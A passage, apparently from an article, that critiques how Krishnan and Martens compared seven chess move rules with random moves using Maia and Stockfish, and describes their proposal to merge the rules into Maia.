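| Discovered check | About 0% | 339 | 18.6 |
| Random legal move | 100% | 328 | 8.3 |

Krishnan and Martens conclude that the rules resemble a beginner's play, since five of the seven are closer to Maia's choices than random moves are. However, all seven are worse than random moves by Stockfish's evaluation.

Neither comparison is quite fair. The random baseline covers every position, while the fork rule, for example, covers only positions where a fork is possible. A bad move may lose more points in those positions. The formula also adds up errors, so three suggestions that each lose 200 points score 200 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.5), or about 426, while a single one scores 200. If the baseline suggests only one move, as its description implies, the adding alone could make a rule look worse than random.

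Even good rules of this kind could not play a full game of chess alone, because in some positions none applies and in others several suggest different moves. Krishnan and Martens therefore proposed adding them to Maia. When a rule applied, its move would replace Maia's, and if several applied, the one with the lowest divergence would take priority. They proposed measuring the rules' value in games against the unmodified Maia, but had not yet played them.
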